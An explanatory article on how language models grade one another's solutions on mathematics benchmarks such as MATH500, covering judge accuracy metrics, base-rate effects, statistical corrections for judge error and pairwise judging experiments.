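# Peer evaluation among language models on mathematical benchmarks such as MATH500

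## What MATH500 is and how models grade one another on it

In peer evaluation, general-purpose language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grade one another's answers. Developers use it because human graders are slow and expensive. They can use a model's verdicts to rank other models, pick the best of several drafts, or reward a new model during training, but each of these uses suffers if the verdicts are wrong. Researchers can measure how often that happens by having models grade answers to mathematics problems and checking the verdicts against an answer key. Several of the main experiments use MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

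The model that grades is the judge, which some papers call the evaluator or verifier. The model whose solution it grades is the evaluatee, which other papers call the generator, solver, candidate or student. One model can fill both roles on the same problems, and much of the research depends on this because it lets researchers compare how well a model solves problems with how well it grades solutions.

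### The problems

MATH500 is a subset of MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, with 7,500 problems for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 relative to its subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level 5 problem in precalculus.

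In a typical problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, counting one all-yellow pair and six pairs of mixed colours. Every problem comes with a worked solution that ends in a short final answer inside a marked box. Models must box their answers too, so that a program can extract the contents and compare them with the key. The program ignores harmless differences in notation, such as 0.5 for 1/2, a missing unit, or the factors of a polynomial in another order.

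When the dataset appeared in 2021, models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of it. Given an hour and no calculator for a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. This proved too pessimistic, as leading models now solve nearly all of MATH500.

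The 500-problem subset was a by-product of research at OpenAI on training models to score each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps. As the labels accumulated on the same 7,500 training problems, the team feared that its models would learn the quirks of those problems. It therefore moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept the remaining 500 for testing. The team drew the 500 uniformly at random, although later papers sometimes describe them as curated. They were not selected for difficulty or quality, and their mix of subjects and levels resembles that of the full test set. Because the subset is small, a model that would solve half of all such problems can easily score four percentage points higher or lower on it.

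### What a known answer adds

A judge that prefers its own essays to another model's 70% of the time may be biased, or it may write better essays. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier studies of self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answers, used conversation or summarisation, where nobody could separate these explanations. Human raters help only partly. Researchers usually score a judge by its agreement with human annotators, and *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this makes the standard itself subjective.

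A model's choice between two solutions to a mathematics problem can be checked against the answer key. If the correct answer is 21 and the judge prefers its own solution, which gives 3, to another that gives 21, the judge has made an error, however well written its solution is.

Grading against the key, though, checks only the final answer and not the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues print a solution by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a problem that asks for the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when a > b > 0 and ab = 8. The solution is a string of false inequalities, but it ends in 8, which is right. A judge that rejected the solution because of its algebra would be marked wrong. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge the same flaw in their own automatic grading. A judge's accuracy on MATH500 therefore measures how often its verdicts match those based on the final answer alone, which is close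 to mathematical correctness on most problems but not identical to it.

### One problem from start to finish

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen models solve problems from MATH500 and other collections, then had the same models grade the solutions. In one MATH500 problem, Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so there are 36 equally likely pairs. The sum is even if both choose 2 (one pair) or both choose an odd prime (25 pairs), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

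**The evaluatee writes a solution.** Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, listed the cases correctly and wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then added the probabilities of all the cases and answered 1. GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, wrote early on that both numbers must be odd, which left out 2 + 2. Its arithmetic was correct, and it answered 25/36.

**An answer checker labels the solution.** The checker is a program or model that decides whether a final answer is equivalent to the one in the key. Zhou and colleagues first used a program called Math-Verify. When Math-Verify could not read an answer or marked it wrong, they tried other string-matching programs and then two language models that were given the key. Both solutions to the primes problem are wrong according to the key.

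The judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. It saw the problem and one solution, but not the answer key. It was told to look for mistakes, ignore length and style, explain its reasoning, and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". This is called reference-free judging, as opposed to reference-based judging, where the judge also sees the key.

The researcher scores each verdict against the label. For Llama's solution, the judge identified the odd-sum case in the total, calculated 13/18 and correctly rejected the solution. For GPT-4o's solution, it repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd, called the reasoning sound and accepted 25/36, which counts as an error.

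Over thousands of verdicts, the share that match the key is the judge's accuracy. It is easy to confuse with task accuracy, the share of problems a model solves when it answers them itself. Judge accuracy also mixes two abilities, so researchers often split it:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects.
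- Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, (TPR + TNR)/2.

On the two solutions above, the judge's TNR is one half and its TPR is undefined, because neither solution was correct. Balanced accuracy is useful because a judge's raw agreement with the key can depend on how often the evaluatee is right. For example, a judge that accepts every solution has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. Its verdicts match the key 90% of the time if the evaluatee solves 90% of the problems, but only 40% of the time if the evaluatee solves 40%. Its balanced accuracy is 50% in both cases. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy and also balanced the sample before judging. From the 64 solutions that each model wrote to each problem, they gave the judges eight, with four correct and four wrong when there were enough of each.

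### The same problem as a pair

In the pointwise procedure described so far, the judge evaluates one solution and labels it correct or incorrect. In pairwise judging, it compares two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one. For example, if another model had answered the primes problem with 13/18, a researcher could show the judge that solution next to GPT-4o's, which gave 25/36. Because exactly one of the two is correct, they are a one-correct pair.

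Chen and colleagues ran this format on MATH500. Their judge replied with A, B or T for a tie, and saw each pair twice, once in each order, because judges tend to be sensitive to which solution comes first. If the judge chose the same solution both times, that solution was the verdict. If it chose a solution once and a tie once, the chosen solution was the verdict. If it chose different solutions, the verdict was a tie. Chen and colleagues computed judge accuracy only on pairs with exactly one correct solution, and counted ties as misses. They left out pairs with two correct solutions, since a choice between those can only reflect style, and pairs with two wrong ones, since those have no right answer.

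Stephan and colleagues gave their judges four options instead: both solutions are correct, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Their design could therefore use Llama's 1 and GPT-4o's 25/36, with "neither" as the right verdict, while Chen and colleagues would drop the pair. Both groups presented each pair in both orders, but Stephan and colleagues averaged the results, whereas Chen and colleagues turned conflicting replies into a tie. On pairs with exactly one correct solution, a judge that always picks whichever solution comes first would score 50% under the averaging rule and zero under the tie rule. Accuracies from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

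Other details of the set-up matter as much. To measure self-preference, Chen and colleagues included the judge's own solution in every pair. They asked the judge about the quality of the answers without mentioning correctness, and by default it replied with a single letter and no written reasoning. In their pointwise experiments, Zhou and colleagues had the judges write an explanation first and asked them explicitly about correctness.

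A pair also gives the judge information that a single solution doesn't. If the two final answers differ, at least one is wrong, which the judge can detect without doing any mathematics. When GPT-4o's solution is paired with the one that reaches 13/18, the second solution includes the case that GPT-4o's left out.

### Three jobs under one name

Researchers use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) for all of this and for a much easier task, checking whether two answers are equivalent. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) used GPT-4.1 for this easier task on MATH500. The prompt included the evaluatee's final answer and the answer in the key, but not the problem. In the prompt's examples, 3/2 and 1.5 are equivalent, as are 72 degrees and 72, but x² + 2x + 1 and y² + 2y + 1 are not.

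| Job | What the model sees | What it returns | Does it test judgement of mathematics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an answer to the key | The final answer and the key, sometimes also the problem and the full solution | Equivalent or not | No |
| Grading one solution | The problem and one solution, no key | Correct or incorrect | Yes |
| Choosing between two solutions | The problem and two solutions, no key | A, B or a tie; or both, A, B or neither | Yes |

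A model can match answers to a key perfectly on problems far beyond its ability, so doing this well is no evidence that it can grade mathematics without one. The two jobs are easy to confuse because the same model may do both in a single study. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B was one of the models that compared final answers with the key and also one of the fifteen judges that graded without it.

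### Two intuitions about grading

People who think about this problem tend to start from one of two ideas, and the ideas point in opposite directions.

Checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to confirm the result is easy. Some MATH500 solutions are also easier to check than to produce. Ebouky and colleagues show Llama-3.1-8B answering 3 when asked for the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491, which is 21. The error is in one line, 2961 = 378 × 7 + 375, where the remainder should be 315. A judge could catch it by redoing the arithmetic on that line, without knowing how to find a greatest common divisor. If most errors were like this, weak models could usefully grade strong ones.

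The other idea is that a model cannot grade a problem it cannot solve. This idea underlies the common practice of using the strongest available model as the judge, and Zhou and colleagues also give an example that supports it. Alice and Bob each hold a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The fifteen models solved this problem in only 7.5% of attempts on average. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest, got the right answer, 1/3. GPT-4o, as judge, checked that solution by solving the problem itself, got 1/5, and rejected the correct solution because the answers did not match.

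The primes problem doesn't fit either idea well. GPT-4o's error is a missing case, so checking its arithmetic line by line doesn't reveal the mistake, and the judge has to count the cases again to notice it. Qwen2.5-72B did reach 13/18 when it graded Llama's solution. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge could solve the problem but did not use that ability on GPT-4o's more coherent text. The evidence for this is slightly weaker than they suggest, because Llama's solution had already listed every case with its probability and the judge only had to drop one. Still, the result is consistent with what other researchers call the "Generative AI Paradox", which Stephan and colleagues mention. According to this idea, producing a solution may be easier for language models than analysing one, whereas people often find the analysis easier.

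## Statistical theory: why a judge's accuracy depends on whom it grades

Each of these ideas predicts how often a judge will be right, but comparing one judge's raw accuracy on weak and strong evaluatees does not test them reliably. Raw accuracy also depends on the share of solutions that are correct, so higher accuracy on one evaluatee need not mean that the judge grades it better.

### Accuracy and pass rate

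Let p be the evaluatee's task accuracy. A verdict matches the key when the judge accepts a correct solution, which happens in a share p × TPR of cases, or rejects a wrong one, which happens in a share (1 − p) × TNR. Therefore

judge accuracy = p·TPR + (1 − p)·TNR.

Where no key exists, people usually report the share of solutions that the judge accepts. This reported pass rate includes the wrong solutions that the judge let through:

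reported pass rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR).

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions, whoever wrote them. It rejects 68% of the wrong answers from a weak evaluatee that solves 40% of the problems, but only 17% of those from a strong evaluatee that solves 95%. This fall in the true negative rate (TNR) follows the pattern that Zhou and colleagues measured, in which TNR drops substantially as evaluatees get stronger, while the true positive rate (TPR) rises only slightly.

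| | Weak evaluatee | Strong evaluatee |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy (p) | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TNR | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reported pass rate | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy of a judge that accepts everything | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Judge accuracy rises by 12 points between the two columns, although the judge misses five out of six wrong answers from the strong evaluatee. A program that always printed "Correct" would score 0.95 on that evaluatee, which is higher than the judge's accuracy. If the TNR had stayed at 0.68, the judge would have scored 0.94. The drop in its ability to catch errors lowers its accuracy by less than three points because only a twentieth of the strong evaluatee's answers are wrong.

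The reported pass rate can also be misleading. For the strong evaluatee it is 0.94, almost exactly right, but only because two kinds of error nearly cancel: out of 500 solutions, the judge rejects about 24 correct ones and accepts about 21 wrong ones. For the weak evaluatee the errors don't cancel, and the reported rate is 17 points too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point where the bias changes sign. The reported rate is too high when p is below (1 − TNR)/[(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)] and too low when p is above it. With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, the crossing point is 0.75. For the strong evaluatee in the table it is 0.94, which happens to be close to the evaluatee's actual accuracy.

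Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that researchers should choose judges by balanced accuracy. In one of their examples, from safety testing, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher raw accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). They prefer A because it has the higher Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the gap between their reported pass rates is J times the true gap, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

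The equal-error-rate condition, which Collot and colleagues list among their limitations, matters because balanced accuracy removes the effect of p but not the effect of changes in TPR or TNR. In the table, balanced accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.56 because the judge separates right from wrong solutions less well on the strong evaluatee. Raw accuracy therefore depends on both the evaluatee's share of correct solutions and the difficulty of spotting its wrong ones, which have opposite effects here. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, criticise most papers for still summarising a judge by a single accuracy number. One-correct pairs avoid the base-rate problem because half of the solutions shown are always correct.

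### Twenty-five wrong answers

Reporting TPR and TNR separately is better, but when the graded model is strong, MATH500 yields too few wrong answers to estimate TNR precisely. A model that solves 95% of the problems leaves only 25. If the judge rejects about half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.10 and the 95% margin of error is about 0.20, so the true TNR could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. TPR is estimated from the 475 correct solutions, and its margin is about 0.02.

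At the TNR of 0.17 in the example, the judge rejects about four of the 25. A Wilson confidence interval, which suits small counts, runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.35. Half of the error in TNR carries over to balanced accuracy, so a five-point difference between two judges on one strong model could easily be chance.

Reducing the margin of error on TNR to 0.05 would take about 384 wrong answers. A model with a 5% error rate would have to attempt nearly 7,700 problems to produce that many, which is more than the whole MATH test set. A model that solves 99% of MATH500 leaves only five wrong answers, so even a couple of wrong labels in the answer key would change the estimate. Researchers can collect more wrong solutions by sampling many attempts at each problem, as Zhou and colleagues did. But these solutions come from the same few problems and often repeat the same mistake, so a hundred of them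 carry less information than a hundred wrong answers to different problems.

### Correcting the pass rate

On MATH500 nobody has to infer p from a judge, because the key gives it. People use judges on tasks without a key, though, and there they would like to remove the judge's errors from the pass rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the formula for the reported pass rate, with the terms in p collected:

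reported rate = (1 − TNR) + p·(TPR + TNR − 1).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (reported rate + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1).

For the weak evaluatee this is (0.572 + 0.68 − 1)/0.63 = 0.40, and for the strong one (0.944 + 0.17 − 1)/0.12 = 0.95. Both are exactly right because the inputs are exact.

In practice the inputs contain errors, which the correction divides by J. For the strong evaluatee J is 0.12, so any error in the reported rate grows more than eightfold. With 500 problems, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.17 even if TPR and TNR were known perfectly. Checking the same 500 answers against a key would give a margin of error of 0.02.

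Usually TPR and TNR also have to come from a sample, a calibration set of solutions that carry both a verdict and a true label. Lee and colleagues combine both sources of uncertainty in one variance:

variance ≈ [R(1 − R)/n + p²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀]/J²,

where R is the reported rate on n unlabelled solutions, and the calibration set holds m₁ correct solutions and m₀ wrong ones. They simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, using 1,000 unlabelled solutions and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 runs, a confidence interval built from this variance contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. An interval built from the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the crossing point.

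An interval that correctly reflects the uncertainty can still be too wide to use. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to two experimental conditions with 48 labelled cases each, and the interval for the difference between them ran from −0.146 to +0.197. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue, only three labelled items fell outside the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for films were negative. Grading a strong model on MATH500 poses the same difficulty because the model gives few wrong answers to label.

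Calibrating a judge requires human labels, which might be better used to measure the evaluatee directly. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge helps. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even when the judge can grade unlimited solutions for free and the evaluatee's accuracy is 0.5, the most favourable value. For an evaluatee that solves 95% of its problems, the same formula requires both rates to be about 0.96. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

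*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit, say 25%, rather than to estimate its score. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.68 will reject 0.05 + 0.63 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the solutions of a model exactly at the limit. The test certifies a model only if the judge's rejection rate is below that figure by a margin that allows for uncertainty in the TPR and TNR.

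The margin makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 verdicts and 100 human labels, the sizes in one of Feng and colleagues' illustrations, and 25 of the labelled solutions are wrong. By their formula, the rejection rate must be below about 16%, and a model needs a true failure rate of about 17% to have an even chance of passing. If the researcher knew TPR and TNR exactly, 24% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". A plain test on the 100 human labels, with no judge, would pass a model at about 18%, so the 10,000 verdicts add nothing here. They would help if the judge were better, and the paper derives the conditions under which this happens. Its experiments were on toxic comments and unsafe replies, not mathematics.

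### Error rates borrowed from another model

The correction would take much less work if a researcher could measure TPR and TNR once and reuse them for every new model. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen formula allows this even when the new model is much better or worse than the one in the calibration set, because TPR and TNR do not depend on p. Reuse requires only that the judge be equally accurate on correct solutions from every model, and equally accurate on wrong ones. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the judge and its prompt stay the same. But Zhou and colleagues found that TNR depends on the evaluatee, so a value measured on one model can't be reused for another.

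In the worked example, applying the weak evaluatee's rates to the strong one gives an estimated accuracy of (0.944 + 0.68 − 1)/0.63 = 0.99, which is further from the true value of 0.95 than the uncorrected rate of 0.94. Applying the strong evaluatee's rates to the weak one gives an impossible accuracy of −2.15.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general error. If a researcher corrects model A's score with rates measured on model B, the bias in a large sample is

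[p·(TPR_A − TPR_B) − (1 − p)·(TNR_A − TNR_B)]/J_B,

where p is A's true accuracy. For a strong model p is near 1, so a difference in TPR does most of the damage and the formula largely forgives a difference in TNR. That is why the first misuse above was off by only four points.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as evaluatees. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In mathematics the evaluatees were almost tied, at 73.8% and 73.5%. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw pass rates put Gemma 4.6 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates widened the gap to 8.9 points, with a confidence interval of 3.0 to 15.6. The judge had accepted 95% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 89% of Gemma's, and the correction treated this difference as lower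 accuracy on Gemma's part. A check for unequal J would not have detected the problem, because the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero.

In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions and only 75% of Gemma's. Some of that gap may reflect the set-up rather than mistakes by the judge. The prompt required accurate and sufficient reasoning, while the answer key covered only the letter, so rejecting a right answer with thin reasoning counted as an error. Either way, reusing Qwen's rates would have given the wrong winner.

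Fresh labels for each evaluatee solve this problem, and they also allow the use of prediction-powered inference, a better estimator than Rogan–Gladen. It takes the reported pass rate and adds the average difference between true label and verdict in the labelled sample. It does not estimate TPR or TNR, so it does not divide by J. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its large-sample variance is smaller than Rogan–Gladen's. In Fiedler's mathematics test, a tuned version with the same total number of labels estimated that Gemma was 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. In biology, it identified the right winner but overestimated the lead, at about 15 points.

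Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled sample has a different share of correct solutions from the data of interest. Rogan–Gladen remains valid when p changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference works with any error rates but needs labels drawn at random from the evaluatee's own solutions. When the evaluatees differ in strength, Zhou and colleagues' results favour prediction-powered inference. Fiedler also proves that the advantages of the two methods cannot be combined, because prediction-powered inference with labels from another model reduces algebraically to Rogan–Gladen, including the division by J. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the error rates into the estimation and can let them vary between kinds of output.

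### Ranking models without labels

Often the goal is only to rank models, which takes less information than estimating their accuracies. If a judge has the same TPR and TNR on every evaluatee, and J is positive, the reported pass rate increases linearly with p. Ranking models by reported pass rate therefore also ranks them by true accuracy, even when the slope and intercept are unknown. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* for two-level scoring with unlimited data. They also prove a version for judges that treat their own solutions differently, provided there are at least two judges and four candidates and each judge grades all other models' solutions consistently.

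With three or more score levels, the result no longer holds, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge grades 100 solutions from each of two models, scoring each solution 1, 2 or 3. It gives model A 20 ones, 60 twos and 20 threes, and model B 40 ones, 15 twos and 45 threes. If the judge is always right, B is better, with an average of 2.05 to A's 2.00. But if the judge marks a quarter of the solutions that deserve a two down to a one, A really earned no ones, 80 twos and 20 threes, and B earned 35 ones, 20 twos and 45 threes. A is then better, by 2.20 to 2.10. The judge's scores are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which model is better. Only true labels or outside knowledge about the judge can do that. Vossler and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the judge explicitly and checking how far the ranking depends on them.

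On MATH500 a judge marks each solution correct or incorrect, and its error rates can vary with the model it grades. The pattern in Zhou and colleagues' data would not change the ranking here. A stronger model produces more correct solutions, and the judge also accepts a larger share of its wrong ones, so both effects raise its reported accuracy. The ranking holds as long as the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct solutions the judge accepts, does not fall for stronger models. The ranking in Fiedler's biology test was wrong because the TPR was much lower for the better model.

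Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a case in which TPR falls systematically. For example, a judge might grade 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, 80 of which are right. One evaluatee gets the same 80 right and ten more, so it agrees with the judge on 90 questions, the 80 both get right and the ten both get wrong. A second evaluatee gets all 100 right and agrees with the judge on only 80. The better model receives the lower score because the judge marks every improvement on its own answers as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely whenever each question has two possible answers and all the evaluatees are right wherever the judge is right. The effect is weaker with open answers, as on MATH500. If none of the evaluatees' wrong answers matched the judge's, the two models would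 tie at 80.

High accuracy gives little protection against such distortions. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with accuracy r can shift a reported pass rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. If we know only that the judge is 90% accurate on both models, the right order is guaranteed only when their true pass rates differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so guaranteeing their order would require a judge more than 99% accurate on each.

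### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues' main result limits how much a judge can reduce the number of true labels needed. A researcher wants to estimate a new model's accuracy p, using true labels for n of its solutions and an unlimited number of judge verdicts. The labels alone give an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/n. Adding the verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²) for any unbiased estimator, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and true label.

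By the theorem, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's accuracy on this evaluatee is at least 0.5 and no higher than the evaluatee's task accuracy. The factor is therefore at most 2, so 100 labels combined with unlimited verdicts are no more informative than 200 labels alone.

The condition compares how often the judge grades this evaluatee correctly with how often the evaluatee solves the problem. The paper's abstract describes it more loosely, as a judge "no more accurate than the evaluated model". For questions with two possible answers, a judge that grades by its own answers is exactly as accurate at grading as at solving. For other questions, its grading and solving accuracy can differ, and the theorem does not apply to a judge that solves fewer problems than the evaluatee if its verdicts are correct more often than the evaluatee's solutions.

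The limit comes from the number of errors the judge must make. If the evaluatee gets 25 of 500 problems wrong, a judge that meets the condition makes at least 25 wrong verdicts. The most useful such judge rejects all 25 wrong solutions and 25 correct ones, so half of its rejections are right, which gives a factor of 1.9. The judge in the worked example does far worse on the strong evaluatee: its accuracy is 0.91, but ρ² is only about 0.013, so unlimited verdicts would save roughly one label in eighty. The theorem does not apply to the weak evaluatee, because the judge's accuracy of 0.79 is above the evaluatee's 0.40, but even there the factor is only 1.6.

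The proof assumes that scores are either right or wrong and that the researcher draws the problems independently at random, without using the verdicts to choose which ones to label. It also covers only unbiased estimators that ignore the content of the problems. Reusing another model's TPR and TNR would avoid the limit because it needs no new labels, but it relies on the assumption that failed in Fiedler's tests. Letting the judge report a degree of confidence helps somewhat. Dorner and colleagues show that for prediction-powered inference the factor of 2 still holds under a corresponding condition.

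In their experiments, the best possible factor was usually well below 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where they used the judge's own answers as the key, the factor for right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 judged conversations on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for all six models. They did not test a judge that looks for the mistake in a worked solution, which might be easier than solving the problem. If it is easier, the limit rises. The factor can reach 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model it grades, and 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

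## Experiments in which the judge chooses between two solutions

Pairs with exactly one correct solution avoid the base-rate problem, but model strength still affects the result in other ways. The result depends on which model wrote the correct solution, whether the judge could have solved the problem, and whether the judge's own solution is in the pair. In the two main experiments, Chen and colleagues always included the judge's own solution, while Stephan and colleagues mostly showed judges the work of other models.

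### Eight judges and 36 pairings

Stephan and colleagues used eight models as both solvers and judges: Llama 3.1 (70 and 8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (72, 14 and 7 billion) and Gemma 2 (27, 9 and 2 billion). One passage of the preprint lists a different set, including Mixtral and Yi, but all the result tables list these eight. The models solved 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K, 254 multiple-choice problems from AQUA-RAT, and 1,516 problems from levels 4 and 5 of MATH, which are harder on average than MATH500.

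The eight models form 36 pairs, 28 of two different models and 8 of a model with itself, using two solutions it wrote to the same problem. The judge compared the two solutions in writing before giving its four-way verdict. The best judges matched the key on about 90% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of AQUA-RAT pairs and 62% of MATH pairs. The MATH results for all eight are below.

| Judge | Task accuracy on MATH | Judge accuracy, all pairs | Judge accuracy, one-correct pairs |
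|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 73.9% | 58.0% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.5% | 62.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.1% | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38.8% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 52.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7% | 51.0% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.2% | 50.4% | 22.6% |

The smaller judges have nearly the same accuracy over all pairs. Gemma 2 2B, which solves 7% of the problems, scores within half a point of Qwen 2.5 7B, which solves 60%. On pairs with exactly one correct solution, however, Gemma does badly, scoring 35 points lower than Qwen. When the final answers agree, Gemma judges 78% of pairs correctly. A model that only compared the final answers, calling matching answers correct and differing answers wrong, would produce roughly this pattern.

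With the four-way format, accuracy on pairs with one correct solution also depends on how often a judge chooses "neither". Gemma 2 27B chose it in 16% of cases across the three datasets, compared with 6% to 8% for the other three large judges. This probably explains some of its low score on those pairs, where "neither" is always wrong. Most judges, however, chose "neither" too rarely. The four best were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong.

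Stephan and colleagues then fitted a linear regression for each of the four large judges, to predict its accuracy on a pairing from the task accuracies of the judge and the two solvers. The fits were close, with R² (the share of the variation that the regression accounts for) between 0.85 and 0.93. But the regressions used all pairs, and much of the fit follows from the judges answering "both correct" in 50% to 55% of cases. The solvers' task accuracies would also predict the score of a program that always answered "both correct" well, because it would be right whenever both solvers were. The regressions also don't test whether better solvers make better judges, because the judge's own task accuracy takes only three values within each regression, one per dataset, and so only distinguishes the datasets.

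### When only the weaker model is right

Pairs with only one correct solution are more informative. For each pairing, Stephan and colleagues compared the judge's accuracy with the gap in task accuracy between the model that was right and the model that was wrong. The two were strongly correlated (they report r² above 0.78). The judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when only the stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when only the weaker model was right.

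Some of their examples, all with Llama 3.1 70B as judge:

| Correct solution by | Wrong solution by | Dataset | Judge accuracy | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH | 49.5% | 206 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 14B | GSM8K | 15.0% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | 14.5% | 62 |

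Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased towards stronger models. They suggest that these models write in a recognisable and convincing style, which misleads the judge when the content is wrong.

Another explanation doesn't require the judge to have any bias about style. Problems that a weak model solves and a strong one doesn't are likely to be ones that strong models in general, including the judge, get wrong. Suppose a strong model and a judge each solve 95% of 80 ordinary problems but 10% of 20 tricky ones, while a weak model solves 30% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the tricky ones. Within each group, their successes are independent. Suppose also that the judge picks the right solution if it can solve the problem and the wrong one if it can't, whichever model wrote them. On about 55 problems, only the strong model is right, and the judge picks correctly on 93% of those.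 On about five, only the weak model is right, and the judge picks correctly on 31% of those, because three quarters of them are tricky.

The lowest MATH figure in the examples fits this explanation especially well. Llama 3.1 70B was comparing its own wrong solution with a correct one from Gemma 2 2B, and because it had already failed the problem once, there was little reason to expect it to choose the correct one. The other two low figures come from very few cases, with the judge right in three verdicts out of 20. Those 20 verdicts cover only about ten problems, because the counts appear to include both presentation orders (1,655 is more than the number of MATH problems).

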